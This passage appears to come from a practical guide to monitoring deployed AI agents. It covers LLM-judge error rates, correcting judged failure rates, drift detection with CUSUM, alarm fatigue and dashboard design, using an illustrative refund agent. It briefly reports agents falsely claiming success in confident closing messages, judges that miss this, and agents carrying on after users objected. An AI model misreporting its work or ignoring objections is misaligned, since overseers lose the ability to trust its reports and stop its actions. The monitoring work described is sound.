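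The improvement eventually levelled off. Luo and Gao tracked one agent in one locale. Over four and a half months, the judges' net detection rate for capability gaps rose by 0.55, while the human reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16 across the four measures. Over the next ten weeks, nearly every score stayed flat, and the judges lost 0.07 on knowledge gaps, about two fifths of their earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit on any measure. Luo and Gao interpret this to mean that they could no longer measure the reviewers' performance, not that the reviewers were perfect, and they report no human score for the period.

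The study can't show which part of the system caused the gains, because new guidelines, new judge versions, reviewer training and changes to the audit sample all came within the same months. The comparisons between people and judges have no confidence intervals, the experts sometimes revised their own reference labels, and all the data come from one company's account of its own system. These limits don't much weaken the finding from the initial audit, which is that a large company ran a panel of judges for over a year before discovering that one of its main figures contained almost no information.

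### How good are other judges?

Judges do much better on well-defined benchmark questions. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges of research reports and of programming agents' full traces. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Doubling that figure and subtracting 1 gives the net detection rate. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net detection rate of 0.89, level with the human reference, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.03. On programming traces, GPT-5.4 scored 0.79 and people scored 0.81. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so the best available judges may now score higher.

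A shop should expect worse results from its own judge, because Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify from the evidence, and real refund disputes include many of both. Their results also vary by the kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.72 on questions about the rules a programming agent must follow, but 0.44 on questions about the agent's use of tools.

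The errors follow patterns that a deployer can plan for. Some judges accept partial evidence as full compliance, while others add conditions that aren't in the requirement. On programming traces, GPT-5.4 was strict and Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient, so replacing one with the other would change the failure rate on a dashboard even if the agent stayed the same. Asking several questions in one call saves money, but every tested model lost accuracy when asked four or five questions about a programming trace, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of three to five votes from the same judge helped, but more votes added little because they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

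*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports one of the best results for a judge of agent runs, which agreed with human judgment on 96% of 941 decisions. Agreement was still strong after correcting for chance, at 0.90 out of 1, though all the runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without that correction, a high agreement figure can be worthless. If 8% of the shop's runs fail, a judge that passes every run misses every failure but still agrees with a perfect reviewer 92% of the time.

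Choosing a judge by its results elsewhere is risky. *MM-ToolSandBox* compared four judges on the same 100 runs, 56 of which most human graders had marked as failures. One judge wrongly passed 2 of the 56, and another passed about 10. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. The judge with the best record on the other test sets came first on one set but ninth on another. Judges also missed successes that left no trace on the screen, such as a deleted database entry, which is a reason to give the judge the ledger as well as the conversation.

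Advani's results are much worse. The best judge ranked a run with a false claim of success as more suspicious than a genuine success only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the outcome, and giving them the correct task specification did not help. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and they had to decide whether a whole task was complete, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about one requirement at a time. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the age of the models or the scope of the question matters more.

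A simple statistical classifier that counted words and phrases did better on the same problem. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or vice versa. A shop would need its own labelled examples to use such a classifier.

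A dashboard can miss a problem that the judge has detected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Most of the notes concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order, but the scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so nearly all of these went under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule.

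The correction formula doesn't work for such a figure because a gate that flags nothing has a TPR and an FPR of 0, which makes the formula divide by zero.

Adding more judges is a common remedy, but the judges can all make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five sets of text answers and found that the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The paper's method scores each verdict's risk of being wrong without using human labels. The score depends on how divided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others' verdicts predict, and how much rewording the instructions or swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. On one set of exam questions, the error rate was 23% overall but 6% in the half of items with the lowest risk scores. Nobody has shown that this works on agent runs, but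 it could help an operator choose which verdicts a person should check.

### How exact is a corrected figure?

Correcting a judged rate removes its bias but makes it less precise. If the shop's judge flags 15.6% of 1,000 runs, the sampling error is about ±2.2 points. Dividing by a net detection rate of 0.70 widens this to ±3.2 points, and dividing by 0.35 would widen it to ±6.4.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the shop estimated the error rates from 100 failed and 100 good runs that people had labelled. The corrected failure rate is still 8%, but the interval runs from roughly 0% to 16%, so the shop can barely rule out that failures have doubled.

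Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. If the rate is 13% rather than 10%, the observed 15.6% corresponds to a true failure rate of 3.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend first labelling about ten good runs and ten failed ones, then dividing the remaining labelling according to the errors found. For the shop's figures, their rule suggests labelling about four good runs for every failed one. With 1,000 labelled good runs instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 12%.

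A shop with that many labels might not need the correction. Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human reviewers' results alone. At a failure rate of 8%, a judge with equal error rates in both directions would need a net detection rate of about 0.88 to do so, and the shop's judge is well below that. If people review 200 random runs and find that 8% failed, the margin is about ±4 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct the judge widens the margin to about ±6 points, however many runs the judge grades.

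The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that on a set of biology exam questions, one judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using error rates measured on one model to correct both models' scores can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

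The refund shop would face this problem whenever the vendor updates the agent's model. Suppose the new model fails twice as often but writes more persuasive messages, and the judge's true-positive rate drops from 0.80 to 0.45. The observed rate is then 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.16 = 15.6%, the same as before the update. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 8%, although the true failure rate is now 16%.

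Fiedler's simulations favour a method that starts from the human reviewers' failure rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. The adjustment is the judge's flag rate on all runs minus its flag rate on the labelled runs, multiplied by a weight. A poor judge gets a small weight, so the result stays close to the human figure. The labels must be recent, because Lee and colleagues show that a basic version of this method becomes biased if the true failure rate has changed since people labelled the sample. The 1978 formula avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are stable. A team that labels a fresh random sample every month should therefore prefer the adjustment method. One that must reuse old labels has to use the formula and assume that the judge's error rates have not changed.

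### What to do before showing a judged score

The deployer should first define failure precisely enough that two reviewers reading the same run would usually agree. "Resolved" is too vague, but a person or a judge can check "The agent refunded an order outside the 30-day limit" if given the delivery date. The deployer should use a database rule instead of the judge for anything the rule can settle, such as a double refund.

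People then have to grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample must include runs that the judge passed. A team that reviews only flagged runs will learn how many flags are false alarms, but not how many failures the judge missed. In the shop's 1,000 runs, the judge flags 156 and passes 844, of which 16 are failures. If reviewers read all 156 flagged runs and a random 200 of the others, they will find 64 failures in the first group and about four in the second. Scaling those four up to all 844 passed runs and adding the 64 gives an estimated overall failure rate of about 8%, with a range of roughly 7% to 11%. This estimate is more precise than one from 356 runs chosen purely at random, because most of the failures are among the flagged runs.

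*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reduce human labelling, by choosing a sample on which the judge agrees with other language models about as often as it does across the whole collection. On text-grading tasks, this cut the number of human labels needed by about a third. The method estimates how closely the judge's scores track human scores, but it does not supply the two error rates that the correction requires.

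The deployer can use the labels to calculate the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the net detection rate, each with an interval. If the interval for the net detection rate is close to zero, the deployer should leave the score off the dashboard, because no correction will make it informative. The deployer should also run a few known failures through the whole system and confirm that they appear on the chart. This test would have revealed the coffee brand's disconnected gate in an afternoon.

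Luo and Gao advise remeasuring the net detection rate after any change to the product, the traffic, the grading guidelines, the way people produce reference labels, or the judge's instructions or model. Until that is done, the chart should mark the change and not join the old and new figures with a line.

A usable entry for the refund agent might read: "Judge flagged 15.6% of runs. Estimated failures 8% (range 7% to 11%), from 356 human reviews, 1–14 November, judge version 3." This takes up more room than a green tick, but it shows the manager that more than half of the flagged runs were probably fine, and how old the evidence is.

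## How quickly can monitoring detect a decline or a rare failure?

A dashboard can show within seconds that a payment tool has crashed, but it may take weeks to show that an agent is performing slightly worse. Success rates vary by chance from day to day, so a small decline becomes visible only after somebody has graded enough runs, however often the dashboard refreshes.

### How many runs it takes to confirm a decline

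Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87% (the shop's figures are again illustrative). To compare a period before the fall with a period after it, the shop needs this many graded runs in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.2031 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 runs in each period.

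If the shop could grade all of its 1,000 daily runs, it would have enough graded runs in two days. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each run grades 40 in an eight-hour day and would need 44 working days. The size of the fall matters even more, because the formula squares it. Confirming a fall to 80% takes only about 200 runs per period, while confirming a fall to 89% takes nearly 15,000. The shop's LLM judge works faster, but its errors would shrink the 3-point fall to 2.1 points on the dashboard, so the shop would need about 5,300 runs per period.

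The formula also assumes that failures occur independently, but one bad update to the order database can make a hundred refunds fail in an afternoon. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, found such clustering in records of self-driving cars dropping out of autonomous mode on California roads. Monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would for Waymo, and three times as much for Pony AI. Once the analysis allowed for this clustering, Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. If refund failures cluster to the same degree, the shop needs two or three times as many runs.

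### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a random sample may contain none. If n reviewed runs include no failure, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Reviewing 3,000 runs would take 600 hours, and if none had failed, the limit would be 0.1%, so the agent could still be making one serious mistake a day.

Pan, Hong and Xie warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid once somebody changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a policy. A vendor that updates its agent every month would therefore have to restart the 3,000 reviews after each update.

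An automatic alarm can check every run, but when failures are rare, most of its alerts will be false. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, and the alarm flags 95% of those runs and 1% of the rest. The table shows what happens over a million runs.

| | Seriously wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Runs that the alarm flags | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. The shop would receive about ten alerts a day and find a real failure roughly every eleven days. Catching all 100 failures would barely raise that share of correct alerts, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 11.

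In targeted sampling, reviewers check the runs where failures are more likely. Suppose 2% of the shop's runs contain a repeated refund call or a refund close to the $100 limit, and these runs account for 80% of the serious errors. The error rate among them is 1 in 250. Reviewing all 20 such runs each day would uncover a serious error about every 12 days, compared with every 500 days for 20 runs picked at random. The shop still needs a small random sample, because a fifth of the serious errors occur in other runs and the targeted runs are chosen only for problems the shop already suspects.

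Another remedy is to send every alert to a second check, such as an LLM judge. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on 161 labelled prompts. The judge caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. Such a judge would reduce the 10,094 alerts above to about 52 correct ones and 520 false ones. About 1 alert in 11 would then be correct, but the shop would miss nearly half of the serious failures.

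This calculation assumes that the judge and the alarm make unrelated mistakes. In Dubey's tests, the judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted data had entered the run. A lightweight statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same set. A team that used this judge to filter that monitor's alerts would therefore discard most of the correct alerts about corrupted data.

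Fixed rules can be a better second check where they apply. One of Dubey's rules recalculates a run's stated total from the tool results and checks that the agent made every required call. The basic version caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. But 63 runs are only enough to show that the rule's false-positive rate is probably below 5%, by the 3 ÷ n rule.

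### Detecting drift with CUSUM

Comparing two periods works well when the shop knows the date of a change, such as a model update. Drift is a change over time in the agent, its inputs or its surroundings that alters the agent's results, and it often has no known starting date. Sequential methods handle this by updating the evidence after every graded run. One of the oldest is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

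*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) applies this method to hospitals, and the same procedure works for refunds. The shop chooses a failure rate it considers normal, say 10%, and a rate it wants to catch, say 20%. Each failed run adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.69 to a running total, and each good run adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.12. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. When the total reaches a chosen limit, an alarm goes off and somebody investigates.

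If the total starts at zero, a failure raises it to 0.69, a good run then lowers it to 0.58, and another failure raises it to 1.27. About six good runs cancel one failure, so the total keeps returning to zero when one run in ten fails and climbs when one in five does. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that without the floor at zero, a long series of good results could push the total low enough to hide a later decline.

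The limit determines how the shop trades false alarms against delay. The next table gives approximate average numbers of graded runs before an alarm.

| Limit | 10% of runs fail (false alarm) | 13% fail | 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 400 | 75 |
| 6 | 15,000 | 1,100 | 120 |

If the shop grades 200 runs a day, a limit of 4 catches a doubling of failures in less than half a day but gives a false alarm every ten days. With a limit of 6, false alarms come about 75 days apart, and a rise to 13% takes nearly six days to detect. These delays are shorter than one would expect from the 1,770 runs per period, partly because CUSUM assumes the normal rate is known. If the agent's failure rate had been 13% all along, the chart would keep signaling a decline that never happened.

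Hubig and colleagues set the limit by simulation. They generate many sequences of results at the normal failure rate, record the highest total in each, and choose the limit that only a small share of sequences exceed. Their simulated hospitals treated 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year, and most of the charts had little chance of detecting a real decline within the year. A shop that keeps a separate chart for each product will have the same difficulty, because each chart covers only a few runs.

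CUSUM can also track telemetry instead of graded results. Dubey trained a monitor on healthy runs to predict each step's telemetry, and accumulated the prediction errors in a CUSUM. When the monitor was applied to a different model on matched tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and distinguished failures from healthy runs barely better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model. A vendor's model update can therefore make the alarm unreliable when it is most needed, unless the operator first recalibrates it on healthy runs from the new version.

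### When the truth arrives late

A quality alarm can't respond to a failure until someone recognises it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days after the decision. Suppose the shop learns of failed refunds through disputed card payments that arrive six weeks later. If the success rate drops from 90% to 87%, the agent will produce 30 extra failures a day, or 1,260 before the first evidence arrives. The CUSUM will then need results from a few hundred runs to detect the drop.

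*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this effect on a simulated system that predicted whether people would seek mental-health treatment. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after performance began to decline. A one-week delay in outcomes postponed the alarm by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With realistic delays of months or years, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended. Monitors that did not need outcomes gave no reliable warning, even as the system's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

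Late outcomes can also be a biased sample. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the measured rate is only out of date if the delay and the choice of which outcomes arrive are unrelated to the system's decisions and to the outcomes themselves. Otherwise the rate is biased, and waiting won't correct it. The shop's rate is biased because card disputes, like customer ratings, tend to leave out mistakes that please the customer, such as a double refund.

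Signals that are available immediately, such as the style of an agent's messages, can fail to reveal a decline in accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when experimenters switched models to working with a growing conversation history, automatic quality scores rose for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout while their accuracy fell. The failing models' replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so an alarm set to detect falling scores would have missed the decline.

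Checks on incoming requests have the opposite weakness, because they can flag changes that don't affect the agent's performance. *Label-Free Detection* cites an earlier study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a highly significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough traffic, a test will detect that customers now buy more kettles than lamps, even if the agent handles kettles just as well.

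### Scheduled test tasks

The shop can avoid waiting for outcomes by repeating a fixed set of its pre-release tests every day. It already knows the correct answers, and a change in results can't come from a different mix of customers.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compare two versions of a model on identical questions. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show whether the model has declined. If the versions are equally good, about half of those changes should be for the worse, and a larger share is evidence that the new version is worse. With about 20,000 benchmark questions, the method identified a fall of 0.3 points as statistically significant. Rerunning an identical model changed 1.3% of results, so some changes are not a sign of decline.

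For a 3-point fall, this comparison needs about 7.85 × (share of tasks whose result changes) ÷ 0.03² tasks. If 9% of results change, that is 785 tasks, less than half of the 1,770 runs per period needed with separate samples. The benefit depends on how consistent the agent is. If every task succeeds 90% of the time before the change and 87% after it, independently on each attempt, about 20% of results will change and the comparison will again need roughly 1,770 tasks.

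Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they make testing more expensive without helping to detect a small decline. Nearly half of the questions in one large benchmark gave the same result across ten slightly randomised attempts. The remaining questions captured 86% to 89% of the changes that two altered versions of the model produced. The refund shop should still keep a few easy tasks that test serious rules, such as the $100 limit, because even one failure there would matter.

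Cost limits how often a team can run such tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. Checking hourly for a year costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a small set of algebra questions.

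Chauvin and colleagues used this method on 189 model services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted four providers about the changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to share details. The method can't tell a harmless hardware change from a worse model. It also works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. The refund shop could use it as a cheap check to decide when to run the full set of test tasks.

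A daily test set also shows whether the agent can succeed at the same task repeatedly. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its average pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage because the shop can send the tenth kind of task to a person.

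The same arithmetic makes "alert if any test fails" a poor rule. With eight independent tasks a day and a 90% success rate, at least one task would fail on 57% of days even if nothing had changed. A CUSUM of the results is a better basis for alerts.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating identical tasks misses much of the variation in real use. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

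| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, through similar steps and at similar cost | Results varied; agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up under tool failures, new data formats and reworded requests | Most models coped with failures and formats, but rewording still troubled many |
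| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved in recent models; the separation generally improved only on customer-service tasks |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare |

Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months in which the models were released, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on a set of general research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. A newer or larger model may therefore not make the refund agent more reliable.

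The shop can add these dimensions to its daily tests. It could phrase the same complaint five ways, as the study did, and check that the decision stays the same. It could also make the payment tool time out on purpose. The study caused faults with a probability of 20%. A similar test might have exposed the double refund for the kettle before a customer received it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe failures. Their evidence on such failures is limited. After removing tasks with errors, they had 26 customer-service tasks, which each model attempted five times under standard conditions, for a total of 130 runs per model. Even if none of the 130 runs had a severe breach, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

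### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a decline can go unnoticed at a company that regularly tests its models. In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

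| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4–12 September |

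The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had messages misrouted repeatedly, because later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones.

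The sample-size formula helps explain why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose the normal success rate was 90% and every misrouted request failed, which overstates the damage. Misrouting 0.8% of traffic would lower the overall rate to 89.3%, and detecting that drop would take about 28,000 graded requests in each period. If 16% were misrouted, about 100 requests in each period would be enough. Because the failures were concentrated on one server type, grouping results by server type would have revealed the problem much sooner.

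Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and releases to small groups first. It admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

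Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failed conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. A deployer with similar rules could ask customers who report a problem for permission to read the conversation, or prepare test tasks that contain no customer data.

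Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and by adding a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error. It committed to building tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and it still asks users to report bad answers because their examples helped it isolate the faults.

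## How should a dashboard be designed so that people act on it?

Detecting a problem is useful only if somebody deals with it. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's workshops who found it unclear what the plan is once an anomaly is detected. A dashboard should therefore give each figure an owner and a planned response, and raise few enough alarms that the owner takes each one seriously.

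### Six panels for the refund agent

The ready-made dashboard in Grafana Labs' *GenAI Agent Observability* has panels for the number of agent runs, cost, latency and logs, but lists none that show whether the agent's work was correct. The refund shop needs these panels and several others. The table shows one possible layout, with illustrative intervals.

| Panel | Question | Refresh | Owner | Response to an alarm |
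|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Can customers reach the agent, and does the payment tool respond? | Every minute | Engineer on call | Undo the latest release or send customers to staff |
| Cost | What does each correctly settled request cost? | Token spend hourly, full figure weekly | Product manager | Read the most expensive runs and limit the number of steps |
| Graded outcomes | What share of refund decisions were wrong? | Judge's flags daily, corrected estimate weekly | Head of customer service | Read flagged runs, rerun the test tasks, and restore the previous version if the decline is real |
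| Rule violations | Did any refund go out twice, too late or above $100 without approval? | Every five minutes | Finance manager | Cut off the agent's access to the refund tool |
| Human takeovers | Can customers reach a person, and are staff keeping up? | Queue every five minutes, causes daily | Support team leader | Add staff or send fewer requests to the agent |
| Coverage | What share of runs did the system record and grade? | Hourly | Monitoring engineer | Repair the recording and mark affected figures as incomplete |

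How often a dashboard updates a figure should depend on how quickly a real change in that figure can be detected. A small rise in wrong decisions takes many graded runs to confirm, so a failure rate updated every minute would mostly show random variation. Exact queries of the payment ledger detect rule violations, so a single violation justifies an alarm.

An alarm should go to someone whose job includes handling the problem. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Whoever receives the alarm must also be able to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or override a system among the requirements for human oversight. If an alarm at midnight shows that an agent is paying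 refunds twice, but only the vendor can disable refunds and its support desk opens at nine, the double payments will continue for nine hours.

The stop control should cut the agent's access to the payment tool, which is more reliable than sending the agent a message to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents, 42 of them as failed interventions or handoffs. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or escalated after the user objected. In another 60 cases, the failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. For irreversible payments, approval beforehand is therefore safer than a fast alarm.

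A hospital trial gives some support for writing the planned response next to the figure. *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox* (Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which 21 Dutch intensive care units received a dashboard on how well they managed patients' pain. Ten units, chosen at random, also received a list of common obstacles and suggested actions. Over six months, the share of patient-shifts (one patient during one eight-hour shift) with adequate pain management rose by 14.8 percentage points in those units and by 4.8 in the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. The units with the list also started lower, at 60% against 69%, and both groups finished at about 74%, so part of the larger gain may reflect more room to improve.

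### What each panel should display

A dashboard should show each estimate with its range and sample size. If last week's entry reads "8% (7% to 11%), from 356 reviews" and this week's reads 9%, the manager can see no reason to act yet. Without the range, any small movement can look like a trend. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results altogether.

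Charts should mark the date of every change to the model, the prompt or the judge. If wrong decisions rise on Tuesday, the owner can see a line labelled "new prompt" on Monday and check that change first. In August 2025, complaints to Anthropic jumped on the day of a routine traffic change, but its engineers lacked a clear way to connect the two.

An overall failure rate can hide a group of customers whom the agent serves badly. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are in Spanish and the agent mishandles 20 of them, while it mishandles 60 of the other 950. The overall failure rate is 8%, but the rate for Spanish requests is 40%. Splitting the figures by language and type of request shows the difference, but leaves a smaller sample in each group. A random review of 200 runs would include about ten in Spanish, and four failures among ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from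 12% to 74%. Reviewers should therefore read extra runs from small groups, then give those runs less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

The dashboard should show direct measurements and estimates in separate parts of the page. If the ledger shows that three refunds went out twice, the finance manager can recover that money today. "About 80 wrong decisions" is an estimate that depends on a judge and a sample. A single "agent health score" that combined the two could rise because replies got faster, even if decisions got worse.

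Each figure should link to the runs behind it, so that the owner of the outcomes panel can click on "156 flagged runs" and read them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The linked page should therefore show the customer's message, the agent's steps and the ledger entry together.

Missing data should appear as missing. If the judge stops working on Friday night and the chart plots its absent flags as zero, the shop will appear to have had no failures that weekend. The coverage panel prevents this by comparing the monitoring system with an independent count. Suppose the shop's message system received 1,000 requests but the monitoring system holds only 940 traces, with an estimated failure rate of 8%. Even ignoring sampling error, the rate for all 1,000 could be as low as 7.5%, if every missing run went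 well, or as high as 13.5%, if every missing run failed. The high end matters because a run that crashes may not record a trace.

### How many alarms can people handle?

The more panels a dashboard has, the more false alarms it raises. If forty panels each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, independently, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With six such panels, it is about 6%. If the panels are not independent, because one database fault can set off ten of them, the false alarms fall on fewer days but arrive in bunches. Either way, forty panels average 0.4 false alarms a day, or 146 a year.

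The shop could instead make each alarm less sensitive. If it wants false alarms on only one day a month, each of the forty panels can raise one only about every three years. With six panels, each could raise one every six months. But less sensitive alarms take longer to detect real problems, as in the earlier CUSUM example, so removing unnecessary alarms delays detection less than making all of them less sensitive.

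Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes the company's policy on which alarms may interrupt an engineer. Every interruption should require urgent action and human thought, because a person can respond with urgency only a few times a day. Less urgent problems go into a queue. Google prefers alarms on symptoms that users experience, such as failed refunds, to alarms on possible causes, such as a busy server. It also considers removing alarm rules that engineers rarely use (less than once a quarter, for some teams).

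The policy reflects Google's experience with Bigtable, its internal database service. Bigtable set off so many alarms that engineers often missed the few problems that affected users. The team switched off its email alerts, temporarily relaxed its performance target and used the time to repair the underlying faults. Google considers this a success, but the evidence is one company's recollection, with no comparison group.

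For the refund agent, only a service failure, a rule violation or an overflowing staff queue should interrupt someone immediately. A rise in cost or judged failures, or a gap in coverage, can wait until the next working morning. Charts for individual customer groups should not have alarms unless the shop suspects a specific problem, because alarms on twenty such charts would bring back the false alarms the shop has just removed.

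Most of the field evidence on alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms, comes from hospitals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false and nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports delayed responses and finds that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms.

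Newer devices have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts and classifies the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline. This evidence strongly suggests that frequent false alarms and poor responses occur together, but we can't use it to set a safe number of alarms for an office team that runs a refund agent.

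Training may reduce false alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of intensive care alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses attended workshops. The number of true alarms also rose, from about 141 to 262, which suggests that something besides the training changed between the two periods.

### Do people notice an agent's mistakes?

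The shop's employees approve refunds above $100, and too many requests can wear them down, just as too many alarms can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests cause decision fatigue until people review them by reflex. The takeover panel should show how many requests each employee handles, how long each decision takes and how often the employee disagrees with the agent. An employee who approves 300 refunds in an hour has 12 seconds for each, so those approvals provide little protection.

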